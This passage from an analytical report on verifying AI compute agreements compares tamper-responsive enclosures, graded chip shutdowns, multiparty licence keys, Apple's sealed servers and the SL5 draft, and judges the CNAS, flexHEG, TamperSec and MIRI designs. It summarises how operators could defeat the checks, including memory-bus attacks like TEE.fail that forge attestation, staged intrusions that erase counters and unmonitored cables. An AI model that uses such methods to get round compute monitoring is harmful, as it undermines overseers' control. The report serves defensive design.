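The rate in the first row is tolerable even with destruction, because about 3,000 accelerators would fail anyway. The second row uses the rate for the new meshes described earlier, with a 1.5% threshold. Destruction at that rate would cost about 9% of the accelerators' original price over four years, well above the 5% that Petrie and Aarne think developers could accept under regulation.

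Putting 72 accelerators in each enclosure doesn't change the average loss if the false alarm rate per enclosure stays the same. There would be 1.4 false alarms a year instead of 100, but each would destroy over $2 million of hardware. A larger enclosure has more surface area and more joints, so its false alarm rate would probably be higher.

The cooling failure is the most worrying case because it doesn't show up in a yearly average. Even with re-enrollment, a center that could process 100 devices a day would need over three months to return all 10,000 to service. A buyer should therefore ask which single fault could set off the most alarms at once, as well as how often one enclosure raises a false alarm.

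### Alarms that someone triggers on purpose

Anyone who can trigger a destructive response can use it to harm the owner. A resentful technician could ruin a sealed rack by drilling into it. A rival who hacked the cooling controls could do much more damage without entering the building.

One way to limit this is to allow permanent damage only after a physical breach, because someone has to breach each enclosure individually. Heat, abnormal voltage and lost connections can affect thousands of devices at once, so they should lead only to a pause or, in extreme cases, key erasure. This rule would have prevented destruction in the cooling failure above. Requiring two different sensors to detect tampering before any destruction would also help, although an intruder could then prevent destruction by disabling only one of them.

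Petrie and Aarne suggest the opposite arrangement, a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable the response at a single point. That suits key erasure, where a missed alarm is usually worse than a false one. For permanent destruction, the extra false alarms may do more harm than the added security prevents.

The operator may also want to set off the alarm. If the counter shows too much computation, the operator could stage an "accidental" intrusion to erase the key that authenticates the reading. Including the latest counter reading in every "all OK" message limits what the operator can hide this way to whatever happened since the last message.

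### Who can switch the chips off

A state that buys chips with an off-switch has to consider that the authority may refuse to renew its licenses during a trade dispute or a war. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement for this reason, even if the technology works. Public designs and independent audits can show that the chip has no hidden controls, but they don't stop the authority from disabling it by refusing to renew the license.

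The authority's keys are also a target. A thief who copied them could issue unlimited licenses, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and required signatures from several independent parties. Slashdot compares a related proposal for multiparty approval of risky training runs to permissive action links, the locks that keep one person from launching a nuclear weapon.

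Petrie and Aarne have suggested licenses that need approval from all or most of a group of governments, according to Ansari. The choice between "all" and "most" matters a great deal, because chips stop when approval doesn't arrive. With five governments, the trade-off is:

| Signatures needed | Stolen keys that would unlock every chip | Refusals that would stop every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
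| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures lets any one government shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. Requiring three of five protects reasonably well against theft and a single hostile member, but not against three members acting together. Ansari reports that nobody has built a prototype of multiparty control over training runs, and that its designers still have to decide what happens when one party doesn't respond.

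Longer licenses give a state more time to negotiate after a refusal but also more time to cheat, so the parties might agree on short licenses for a site under suspicion and longer ones elsewhere.

### Graded responses

A device can also respond in steps. Thales HSMs lock after a tamper event until "the appropriate authority" clears it or someone resets the module. In a bank, that authority is the HSM's owner, but in a governed server it would have to be the verifier, and the operator should have no way to reset the lock.

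Slowing the chip down is another intermediate step. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. At that speed, DeepSeek's 56-day run would take about 15 years, but the operator could still run diagnostics and save its data.

Ma and Forzani propose restricting parts of a chip's memory system, which gives finer control than a complete shutdown. They object that a shutdown interrupts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, their strongest restrictions cut performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. Slowing access to one shared memory had a large effect while a model was generating an answer but almost none while it was processing the question. The simulations covered the use of models but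 not training. The method still needs an enclosure, because Ma and Forzani assumed that nobody could alter the chip.

For a governed server, the steps could look like this:

| Event | What the device does at once | What the parties do next |
|---|---|---|
| The whole site falls silent | Keeps running and stores signed messages | Check the messages when the connection returns |
| One device falls silent | Keeps running if it can | Match it to a declared fault or inspect it |
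| Abnormal heat or voltage | Pauses and keeps its keys, unless the reading is extreme | The verifier clears the alarm after an explanation |
| Someone pierces the enclosure | Erases its keys, clears the model and stops | Examine the device, then re-enroll it or withhold its license |
| A state expels the inspectors | Runs until its license expires | The authority decides whether to renew |

The last two rows require chips that can't run without a license or after their key is erased. Until such chips exist, only a destructive response could stop a state that opens the enclosures. The parties would have to decide whether that protection justifies the losses from false alarms.

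## What data centers do today to protect confidential computing

Graded responses for AI chips are still proposals, but data center operators already run servers that handle other people's secrets. Many use confidential computing, which runs software in a processor-protected area that the machine's operator can't read. Remote users can get proof of what software is running there, but that proof depends on the physical protection of the processor, because anyone who can tamper with the hardware may be able to forge it.

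### Apple's sealed servers

Apple gives probably the fullest public account of how a company physically protects AI servers. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. A server has to decrypt each request to answer it, and Apple promises that even its own staff can't read the data in the meantime. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 announcement, describes these steps:

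1. The manufacturer lists the components of each server and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. It seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again, using data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys, which depend on an identifier inside its security processor.
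5. Customers' devices refuse to send data to any server without a valid certificate.

This is close to what an inspector would do with a governed server, except that Apple is checking its own hardware. Apple doesn't explain in the announcement what the tamper switch does if someone opens the case, or how often anyone examines a server in service.

Apple's threat model also includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access who can extract data from a running server. Apple tries to make such attacks too expensive and conspicuous to carry out on many servers, and to prevent an attacker who controls a few servers from choosing whose data they see. Requests carry no information that identifies the user, a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers.

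If an attacker controls ten of 10,000 servers, each request has a 0.1% chance of reaching one of them. If someone sends 1,000 requests, the attacker has about a 63% chance of reading at least one, but can't steer that person's requests to the compromised servers.

Spreading requests this way would not protect model weights, because every server that runs a model holds a copy of them.

### What outsiders can check

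Apple promised to publish the software for every production version of Private Cloud Compute and to record its fingerprint in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. A customer's device sends data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in that log. Researchers can run the software on a simulated server on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards for reported flaws, including attacks that start from physical or internal access.

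These tools check software. A researcher at home can't compare a server with its factory images or find out whether anyone has opened it, so she has to trust Apple and its observer on both points.

Apple's security guide for PCC has chapters on hardware integrity and anticipated attacks, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reported in July that Apple planned to update the guide later that year. A verifier who wants to copy Apple's procedure should check whether the current edition also covers the servers in Google's data centers.

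### Apple as Google's customer

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, on servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Google owns the machines, so Apple's position is similar to a verifier's.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in its fleet, and nobody can remove an entry without leaving a trace. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must rely on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone would not be enough to pass off an unprotected server as a protected one.

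Both ideas would suit an AI agreement. But a ledger only records which hardware joined the fleet, so the verifier needs other evidence that nobody has opened the hardware since. Using chips from two vendors also gives less protection against an operator who has both in the same building and can attack each in turn.

Apple can also expect Google to cooperate, because Google wants to keep a large customer. That might change if a government intervened. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen to the privacy guarantees if Google had to comply with a government request that would not have applied to Apple.

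Apple has also ranked cloud AI services on a four-level scale, according to Converge Digest. Services at Level 0 protect data mostly through company policies. Only the highest level, Level 3, includes defenses against hardware supply-chain attacks. A customer could use the scale to ask a cloud company which of its promises depend on hardware and which depend on staff following the rules.

### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

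Google, Microsoft and Amazon all say they protect their data centers with guards, cameras and several identity checks between the gate and the servers, and that they erase or destroy old storage drives. Meta runs its data centers mainly for its own services, so it has had fewer outside customers to reassure.

These general descriptions are mostly about buildings, whereas a verifier needs to know about individual servers. She should ask each operator:

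- Is there a locked cage around the racks, and who can open it?
- Do cameras show the front and back of every rack, and how long does the operator keep the recordings?
- Does opening a server trigger a switch, and does the event appear in a record that the operator can't edit?
- What happens to failed accelerators and memory modules, as well as to drives?

If an operator has published no answer and won't give one, the verifier should assume that the protection doesn't exist.

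### What confidential computing promises

Intel and AMD build confidential computing into their server processors. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that a customer rents. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's administrators and other customers can't read it. It also signs an attestation that lets the customer check the software before sending any data. Intel's older SGX does the same for part of a single program.

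Nvidia extends this protection to its AI chips. But as Thiergart and colleagues point out in their draft security standard, Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor's protected area to isolate their memory and verify code. If that area fails, the AI chip loses part of its protection too.

These products exclude physical attacks from their threat models. This may be acceptable to a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers and curious administrators and trusts the company to keep strangers away from the servers, but it is not acceptable to a verifier who mainly suspects the data center's owner.

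### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that showed how much depends on this exclusion. All three used inexpensive hardware to intercept traffic between a processor and its memory.

| Attack | Type of memory | Protections undermined | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 |
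| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and through them Nvidia's attestation | Under $1,000 |

TEE.fail matters most for current AI servers because it works on DDR5, the newer type of memory. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, according to The Hacker News (2025). Some of their equipment was secondhand, CyberInsider reports. With those keys, an attacker could run AI software without any protection while Nvidia's attestation reported that the protection was working. The failure spread to Nvidia's chips because their attestation relies on the protected virtual machines that TEE.fail had broken, according to SecurityWeek.

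The processors encrypt their memory, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who sees the text repeat learns something about the data. The designers assumed that nobody would be observing the encrypted text. One fix is to add fresh randomness each time the processor writes to memory, which takes extra storage and time. Another is to put the processor and its memory inside one tamper boundary, so nobody can reach the connection between them without triggering a sensor.

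Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that requires control of the server's operating system. An outsider would struggle to get that control and physical access to the server, but a data center operator already has both. At three minutes per server, one person could attack all 512 servers in the earlier DeepSeek-sized example in about 26 hours, compared with the nearly three years estimated for breaching sealed servers.

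The operator may not need to attack all 512, because a key extracted from one machine can sign false statements about others until somebody notices and revokes it. The verifier should therefore reject any key that appears to be in use on two machines at once, and link each key to a server that somebody has physically examined.

Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail but, according to SC Media, did not intend to issue mitigations. They consider such physical attacks outside their threat models. This is consistent with what they had promised, although customers who had read only the marketing might have expected more protection. That was their position in October 2025, so buyers should ask both companies whether any processor released since then encrypts its memory differently.

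Physical protection wouldn't stop every attack on confidential computing. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated part of AMD's protection using only software, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data.

### Evidence about the room

These results mean that a remote user needs evidence of where the machine is and who can touch it, which attestation alone can't supply.

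Response times can help a little in locating the key that a device uses to prove its identity. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a correct reply arrives within one millisecond of the request, the key must be within about 100 km. But it could be in the declared hall, in an unguarded workshop next door, or, if it was stolen, in an ordinary computer.

The evidence would be better if a person examined the server in its rack and recorded its public key, serial number and location. That person or their organization would then sign a certificate that expires after a few months, since inspections go out of date. If somebody opened the server, a tamper switch would erase its key, and the verifier would cancel the certificate. Apple's certificates already record that a server passed its checks on arrival. For an AI agreement, somebody independent of the operator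 would have to do the checks and issue the certificates.

### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues go much further than current commercial practice. Their draft, dated March 2026 and released more widely in May, describes Security Level 5 (SL5), meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It adapts US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence:

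| Part of the site | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling | A continuous barrier without gaps; no windows unless safety rules demand them |
| Entrances | Two interlocking doors, several identity checks, and sensors that detect a second person following the first |
| People inside | At least two authorized people at all times; a constant escort for everyone else |
| Alarms | Sensors at every entrance and motion detectors inside; guards respond within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the secrets are stored |
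| Racks that process protected models | Metal shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels between 1 kHz and 10 GHz |
| Accelerators | Tamper protection wherever data exists in unencrypted form |

Even the faster guards might arrive too late to stop a three-minute attack by someone already inside. Keeping two people in the room helps if they aren't working together. The accelerator also needs to react, so the draft allows for a tamper response that erases sensitive data.

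The draft leaves the choice of tamper protection to each organization's risk assessment. It doesn't specify which holes a sensor must detect, how quickly the device must react, or how many false alarms are acceptable. Two companies with very different enclosures could therefore both claim to comply. The Level 4 rules described earlier are more specific.

The shielding requirement is easier to test. A reduction of 100 decibels makes a signal ten billion times weaker. Suppose a hidden transmitter inside the rack emits 0.1 watts in all directions, and a receiver ten meters away has an antenna with an effective area of 100 cm². Through this shielding, the receiver could pick up at most about 28,000 bits per second, even if thermal noise were the only interference. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about nine years. As with MIRI's limits, a signing key could still leak in a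 fraction of a second. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

Some of the requirements conflict with what a treaty verifier would want. The draft bans conferencing equipment, such as cameras and microphones, from protected rooms. Read literally, the ban might exclude the sensors that Harack and colleagues want in a monitored hall. An operator following both proposals would need an exception for them.

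No operator appears to have publicly claimed to meet SL5. The draft aims to make that possible by 2028 or 2029, and it covers only measures that take years to prepare. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but, according to the acknowledgments, don't necessarily endorse the whole document. NIST (2026) included a talk on SL5 in a July workshop on AI data center security, which shows official interest but not adoption.

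RAND is more optimistic about data centers that only run trained models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators could build SL5 facilities today with proven technology, by strictly separating systems and connecting them with data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. Thiergart and colleagues, who also cover training, are unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Training requires much more two-way traffic between machines, which may explain part of the difference.

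If an operator claimed to meet SL5, a verifier would need to know who had checked. Under the draft, the organization's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. A company that wants to protect its models has a reason to be strict with itself, which a company suspected of breaking a treaty lacks.

### Who can check each practice

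Most of these measures protect an operator against outsiders and its own staff, while a treaty must also guard against the operator:

| Practice | Who performs it | Who can check it | Attacker it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, doors and cameras | Operator | Auditors or customers whom the operator admits | Burglars and unauthorized staff |
| Destruction of old drives | Operator or its contractor | Auditors, if records exist | Anyone who obtains discarded parts |
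| Component images and sealing | Apple's manufacturing process | Apple | Someone who alters a server before or during delivery |
| Checks on arrival | Several Apple teams | The outside observer | The same attacker, or a dishonest employee |
| Ledger of Google's hardware | Apple | Anyone with access to the ledger and the machines | Someone who swaps or adds hardware |
| Public software log | Apple | Any researcher, and customers' devices automatically | An operator or employee who installs different software |
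| Confidential computing | Chip makers and cloud company | The remote user, through attestation | Hackers and administrators without physical access |
| SL5 rooms and shielded racks | Operator | The operator's own security officer, under the draft | Foreign states and insiders |

An inspector could take over some of these tasks. She could photograph the components, fit the seals, keep the ledger and issue the certificates. None of this would require a new type of chip. She can't replace the guards as easily, because the operator will want its own people at the doors. Either both sides would need to post guards there, or she would need seals and sensors that work even if the guards are loyal to the operator.

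## Judging the enclosure designs proposed for AI governance

Several groups have proposed ways to protect AI chips that should work even if the guards are loyal to the operator. A reviewer can ask the same seven questions about each design. What is inside the protected boundary? How does the design sense an intrusion, and what happens next? What happens without power? How does heat escape, and how do technicians make repairs? Who has tried to break it? Most of these designs exist mainly on paper, so the last question has the fewest answers.

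### CNAS: a security module with stronger protection over time

The security module that CNAS proposed in January 2024 would be on every high-performance data center AI chip. It would block chips with outdated software, so owners would have to install the fix whenever someone found a flaw. The approved software could also attest to how the owner used the chip, for example how much computation a training run took.

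Chips sold by AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But CNAS warned that commercial versions are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. TEE.fail, the attack on processor memory described in the previous section, later confirmed this.

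CNAS therefore proposed strengthening protection in steps. Firmware updates would first add an early form of operating license to exported chips, as an extra precaution where buyers might divert them. The tamper-evident chips discussed earlier would come next, followed by generations that are harder to open.

If leading firms had started at once, they would have achieved adequate hardware security between July 2025 and January 2028, based on the estimate of 18 months to four years. To persuade them, CNAS wanted the US government to promise chip firms access to export markets in return for specific security features. It also proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of existing AI chips. This would be a cheap way to learn how much hardening those chips need.

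The enclosure itself gets less attention. CNAS defines a tamper-proof enclosure as one that prevents anyone from modifying the chip without compromising its operation, and suggests that academic and commercial laboratories could develop it. Its summary of the design does not specify which sensors to use, how to cool the chip or how to repair it.

### FlexHEG: a checking processor inside an enclosure

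Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) give the enclosure a larger role. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a small additional processor. That processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read, block or encrypt any data passing between them.

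Petrie and Aarne developed the idea further in their 2025 report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, and named the additional part the guarantee processor. If an agreement limits the size of training runs, this processor runs a program that counts computation. If the parties later agree on a different rule, enough of them must sign a new program, but they don't need to change the hardware.

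Petrie and Aarne keep the processor and the enclosure separate because each is simpler to design and deploy on its own, and because rival governments may want different parties to make them. A separate processor can also be small enough to audit, and its maker can publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets.

A drawback of the separation is that the processor's readings are only as trustworthy as the enclosure around the wires that supply them. The British payment terminals were vulnerable even though their modules were well made, so one team should test the processor and enclosure together, even if different companies make them.

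### Where the guarantee processor gets its information

The strongest arrangement is what Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, in which the guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's data path. There it can monitor and control what goes in and out, even if the accelerator can't be trusted. They consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to add an interlock, because a data center can replace one company's card with another's.

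But most of the traffic between nearby chips bypasses the network card. An H100's NVLink connections can carry about seven times as much data as its connection to the card. A processor on the card would have to learn about the bypassing traffic by reading the accelerator's memory, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify those readings. Petrie and Aarne leave the question of how difficult that would be for further research.

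To catch false claims, the processor could repeat a small sample of the accelerator's calculations. Ideally, it would keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

The parties also need to know that the guarantee processor has no backdoor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and use the majority output. This protects against one bad processor, as long as the others don't have the same flaw.

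### Three versions of the flexHEG enclosure

**The tamper-evident version** uses seals, locks and cameras, so it depends on inspections.

**The PUF version** derives its key from the enclosure, for example from a conductive mesh in the wall. Like the PUF covers described earlier, it needs active sensing while the chip is running. Whenever the device derives the key, the key passes through ordinary wires and memory, where an attacker with laboratory equipment might read it. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing these wires and memory where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF.

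**The tamper-responsive version** has a battery-backed mesh or radio system and sensors for heat, voltage, radiation and lasers. When these detect tampering, they trigger the erasing or disabling mechanisms described earlier. It is the only one of the three versions meant to stop a state that has openly abandoned an agreement.

All three versions could use the cooling layouts discussed earlier, though nobody appears to have tested them for this purpose. Petrie and Aarne ideally want flexHEG to work with both air and liquid cooling, fit standard racks and add only 1–2% to costs in typical use.

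### The project to build a tamper-evident enclosure

Petrie and Aarne chose the tamper-evident version for their development plan. They expect the whole effort to cost $10 million to $100 million and divide it into four projects:

| Project | Estimated work in person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of what the accelerators computed | About 24 |
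| Automatic checks of that record | 4 for basic rules, at least 14 with more sophisticated ones |

The enclosure team would start by studying how data centers guard and maintain their hardware. It would then survey seals, locks and cameras, test the best options in realistic conditions, and write rules to stop anyone from disguising tampering as maintenance. Ideally, outside specialists would try to defeat the resulting design. The team would aim for one that data centers could deploy within one to three years.

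The enclosure accounts for only about 5–11% of the estimated work, which looks low given how often testers have defeated ordinary seals. The estimate assumes the team adapts existing methods, and it may leave out much of the cost of testing. If testers received 100 sealed servers, a sample size in line with Johnston and Garcia's advice, the four $30,000 chips in each would bring the cost of chips to $12 million. Broken chips could replace most of these chips, but testers need working hardware to test for heat and false alarms.

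Petrie and Aarne say they don't know how often accelerators need maintenance or how far operators could reduce it. They are also unsure how easily flexHEG would fit into current hardware. If it fits easily, they expect deployment within two to four years, or between 2027 and 2029. Only the fastest outcome would meet their goal of being ready for large-scale deployment by 2027.

### The prototypes planned for 2025

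A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), had been much more ambitious. It required that even highly sophisticated tampering be unable to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the device. It also argued that such devices would remove the need for chip registries and even human inspections. It predicted that a consolidated research effort would produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. The target was at least level 7 on a common scale of technical readiness, where level 7 means a prototype that works in its intended environment.

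The memo's plans for power show how demanding this was. Besides batteries, it considered supplying power throughout shipment, as carriers do for refrigerated goods. It also considered a mechanism that destroys the chip whenever the power fails. If 1% of 10,000 spare accelerators lost their backup power in a year, that mechanism would destroy $3 million of hardware even if no one attacked it.

The public evidence of progress since then is mixed:

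- In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues described work on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.
- By April 2025 there was also a flexHEG prototype that took detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use, according to Petrie and Aarne. This tests a way of monitoring the chip rather than an enclosure.
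- A team in the directory of PL Network says in an undated entry that it has demonstrated prototypes of "tamper-proof compute hardware" and raised philanthropic funding. This is the team's own claim, and a demonstration is not a security test.
- In 2026 Petrie and Drotos published code for the off-switch blocks described earlier, which protect the chip from within and do not depend on an enclosure.

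By late 2026, developers had demonstrated some of the parts but had not publicly proved that a complete device can withstand a skilled attack. Companies or governments may have built more than they have published. The memo's date depended on a consolidated research effort, so a missed deadline would not prove that the technology is impossible. In their longer report of the same month, Petrie and colleagues expected research and development to take several years and were uncertain how much security it could achieve.

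### TamperSec: a company's claims

TamperSec is a company developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, it claims its product prevents nanometer-scale modifications to AI chips. This is supposed to stop attackers from extracting data, stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip.

TamperSec advertised an engineering job that included designing sensor layers and conductive traces for tamper detection. This suggests that the design involves something like a mesh and that the company was still developing its sensors. Sensors can only trigger a response to tampering, so "prevents" is a strong word for what they do.

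In a comment on the same forum, jonathan h argued that existing ion-beam machines can make changes small enough to edit an H100's circuits. That would make the threat realistic, but the comment takes the size of the chip's smallest features from the AI model Claude. It also gives no evidence that the enclosure would stop such an attack.

A job advertisement cannot replace a specification, so before relying on the product, a buyer should ask TamperSec for the smallest hole it detects, its response time, its false-alarm rate and how much heat it can remove. The buyer should also ask for an independent test report and speak to a customer who has used the enclosure in a working data center.

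### MIRI: guard the site and repeat the work

Cankaya describes a different approach in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI: leave ordinary servers in a guarded building and check their work. He thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely soon, "if ever". Seals, PUFs and signing keys can help, but he does not rely on them alone.

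Cankaya makes a strong case against trusting a shared processor. Researchers have built a hardware backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding a component or altering the layout. Such a change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope, which weakens the plan to compare guarantee processors with a published design. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

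His system builds on the traffic recording described earlier. It repeats the sampled computations in an isolated audit room in the operator's data center, where at least three groups of computers do the same work. The operator trusts one group, the verifier another and an outside party the third. The room releases a short result only if the groups' outputs match. If they differ, the parties investigate.

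Each party can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculations without trusting them. A small trusted computer sends a chip the inputs but not the answer the operator claimed, so the chip can't just return that answer. The trusted computer then compares the chip's result with the claimed answer.

### What MIRI's approach gains

The approach works with existing accelerators and needs no sealed cover around each one. The servers can presumably keep most of their normal cooling, and a technician can replace a chip under supervision without breaking a mesh. A false alarm leads to an investigation but does not destroy anything.

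Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. Nobody has yet built the complete system to see whether it can meet these requirements.

Random checks also require relatively little work. If 3,000 randomly chosen computations all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the recorded computations were false. But Cankaya assumes about 17 billion requests a day for 200,000 chips, and 0.1% of those is 17 million. The verifier would need many more checks if a few thousand forbidden requests could do serious harm.

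Repeating a computation exactly requires knowing details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but his software is not yet efficient. Training is harder to check than answering users' requests, because chips exchange far more data during training. The monitored area may have to include a whole training cluster, unless engineers find an affordable way to sample the fastest links.

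### What inspectors still have to do

Cankaya shifts inspection from the chips to the building and its cables. Guards, cameras or sensors must continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds. They must also watch the outer perimeter and the monitoring equipment's cables. Inspectors occasionally examine a sample of the optical splitters, one-way links, sensors and any seals.

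An unmonitored cable could defeat the system by letting servers receive forbidden work and return the results without leaving a record. Cankaya therefore lists as an open research problem how to design tamper-evident enclosures that can be quickly mass-produced and fitted to existing hardware. He also leaves open how to install the monitoring devices securely and supply them with power.

Another unsolved problem is how to interpret a failed check, which could result from cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate. Cankaya asks outside experts to help with this and with his description of possible attackers, which he considers underdeveloped.

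Like any scheme that relies on discovery, the system also can't stop a state that has expelled the inspectors from using its chips.

The two approaches could work together in the audit room. The room may need only three racks, but it holds model weights and customer data alongside computers that the verifier controls, so even a few leaked bits could matter. A key-erasing enclosure would be much easier to build, cool and test for three racks than for the 1,400 racks of a 100,000-chip site.

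### Answers to the seven questions

A blank cell means that the source gives no answer.

| Question | FlexHEG, tamper-evident | FlexHEG, PUF | FlexHEG, tamper-responsive | CNAS summary | TamperSec advertisement | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is inside? | Accelerators and guarantee processor | Accelerators and guarantee processor | Accelerators and guarantee processor | AI chip with a security module | AI hardware | Ordinary servers in a guarded site |
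| How does it sense intrusion? | Inspectors check seals and cameras | Damage changes the key | Mesh or radio, plus other sensors | Inspectors look for lasting marks | Sensor layers and conductive traces | Guards, cameras, signal sensors and traffic records |
| What happens next? | Investigation | The device loses its key | It erases secrets, disables the chip or both | | | Investigation |
| What happens without power? | Seals still show tampering | Damage still changes the key | A battery runs the sensors | | | Missing records alert the verifier |
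| How does heat leave? | Four possible layouts | Four possible layouts | Four possible layouts | | | |
| How do repairs work? | Maintenance rules still to be written | Preferably none; spare chips | Preferably none; spare chips | | | Supervised access |
| Who has tried to break it? | Outside testing proposed | | | Testing program and public prize proposed | | Criticism of the draft invited; laboratory tests to follow |
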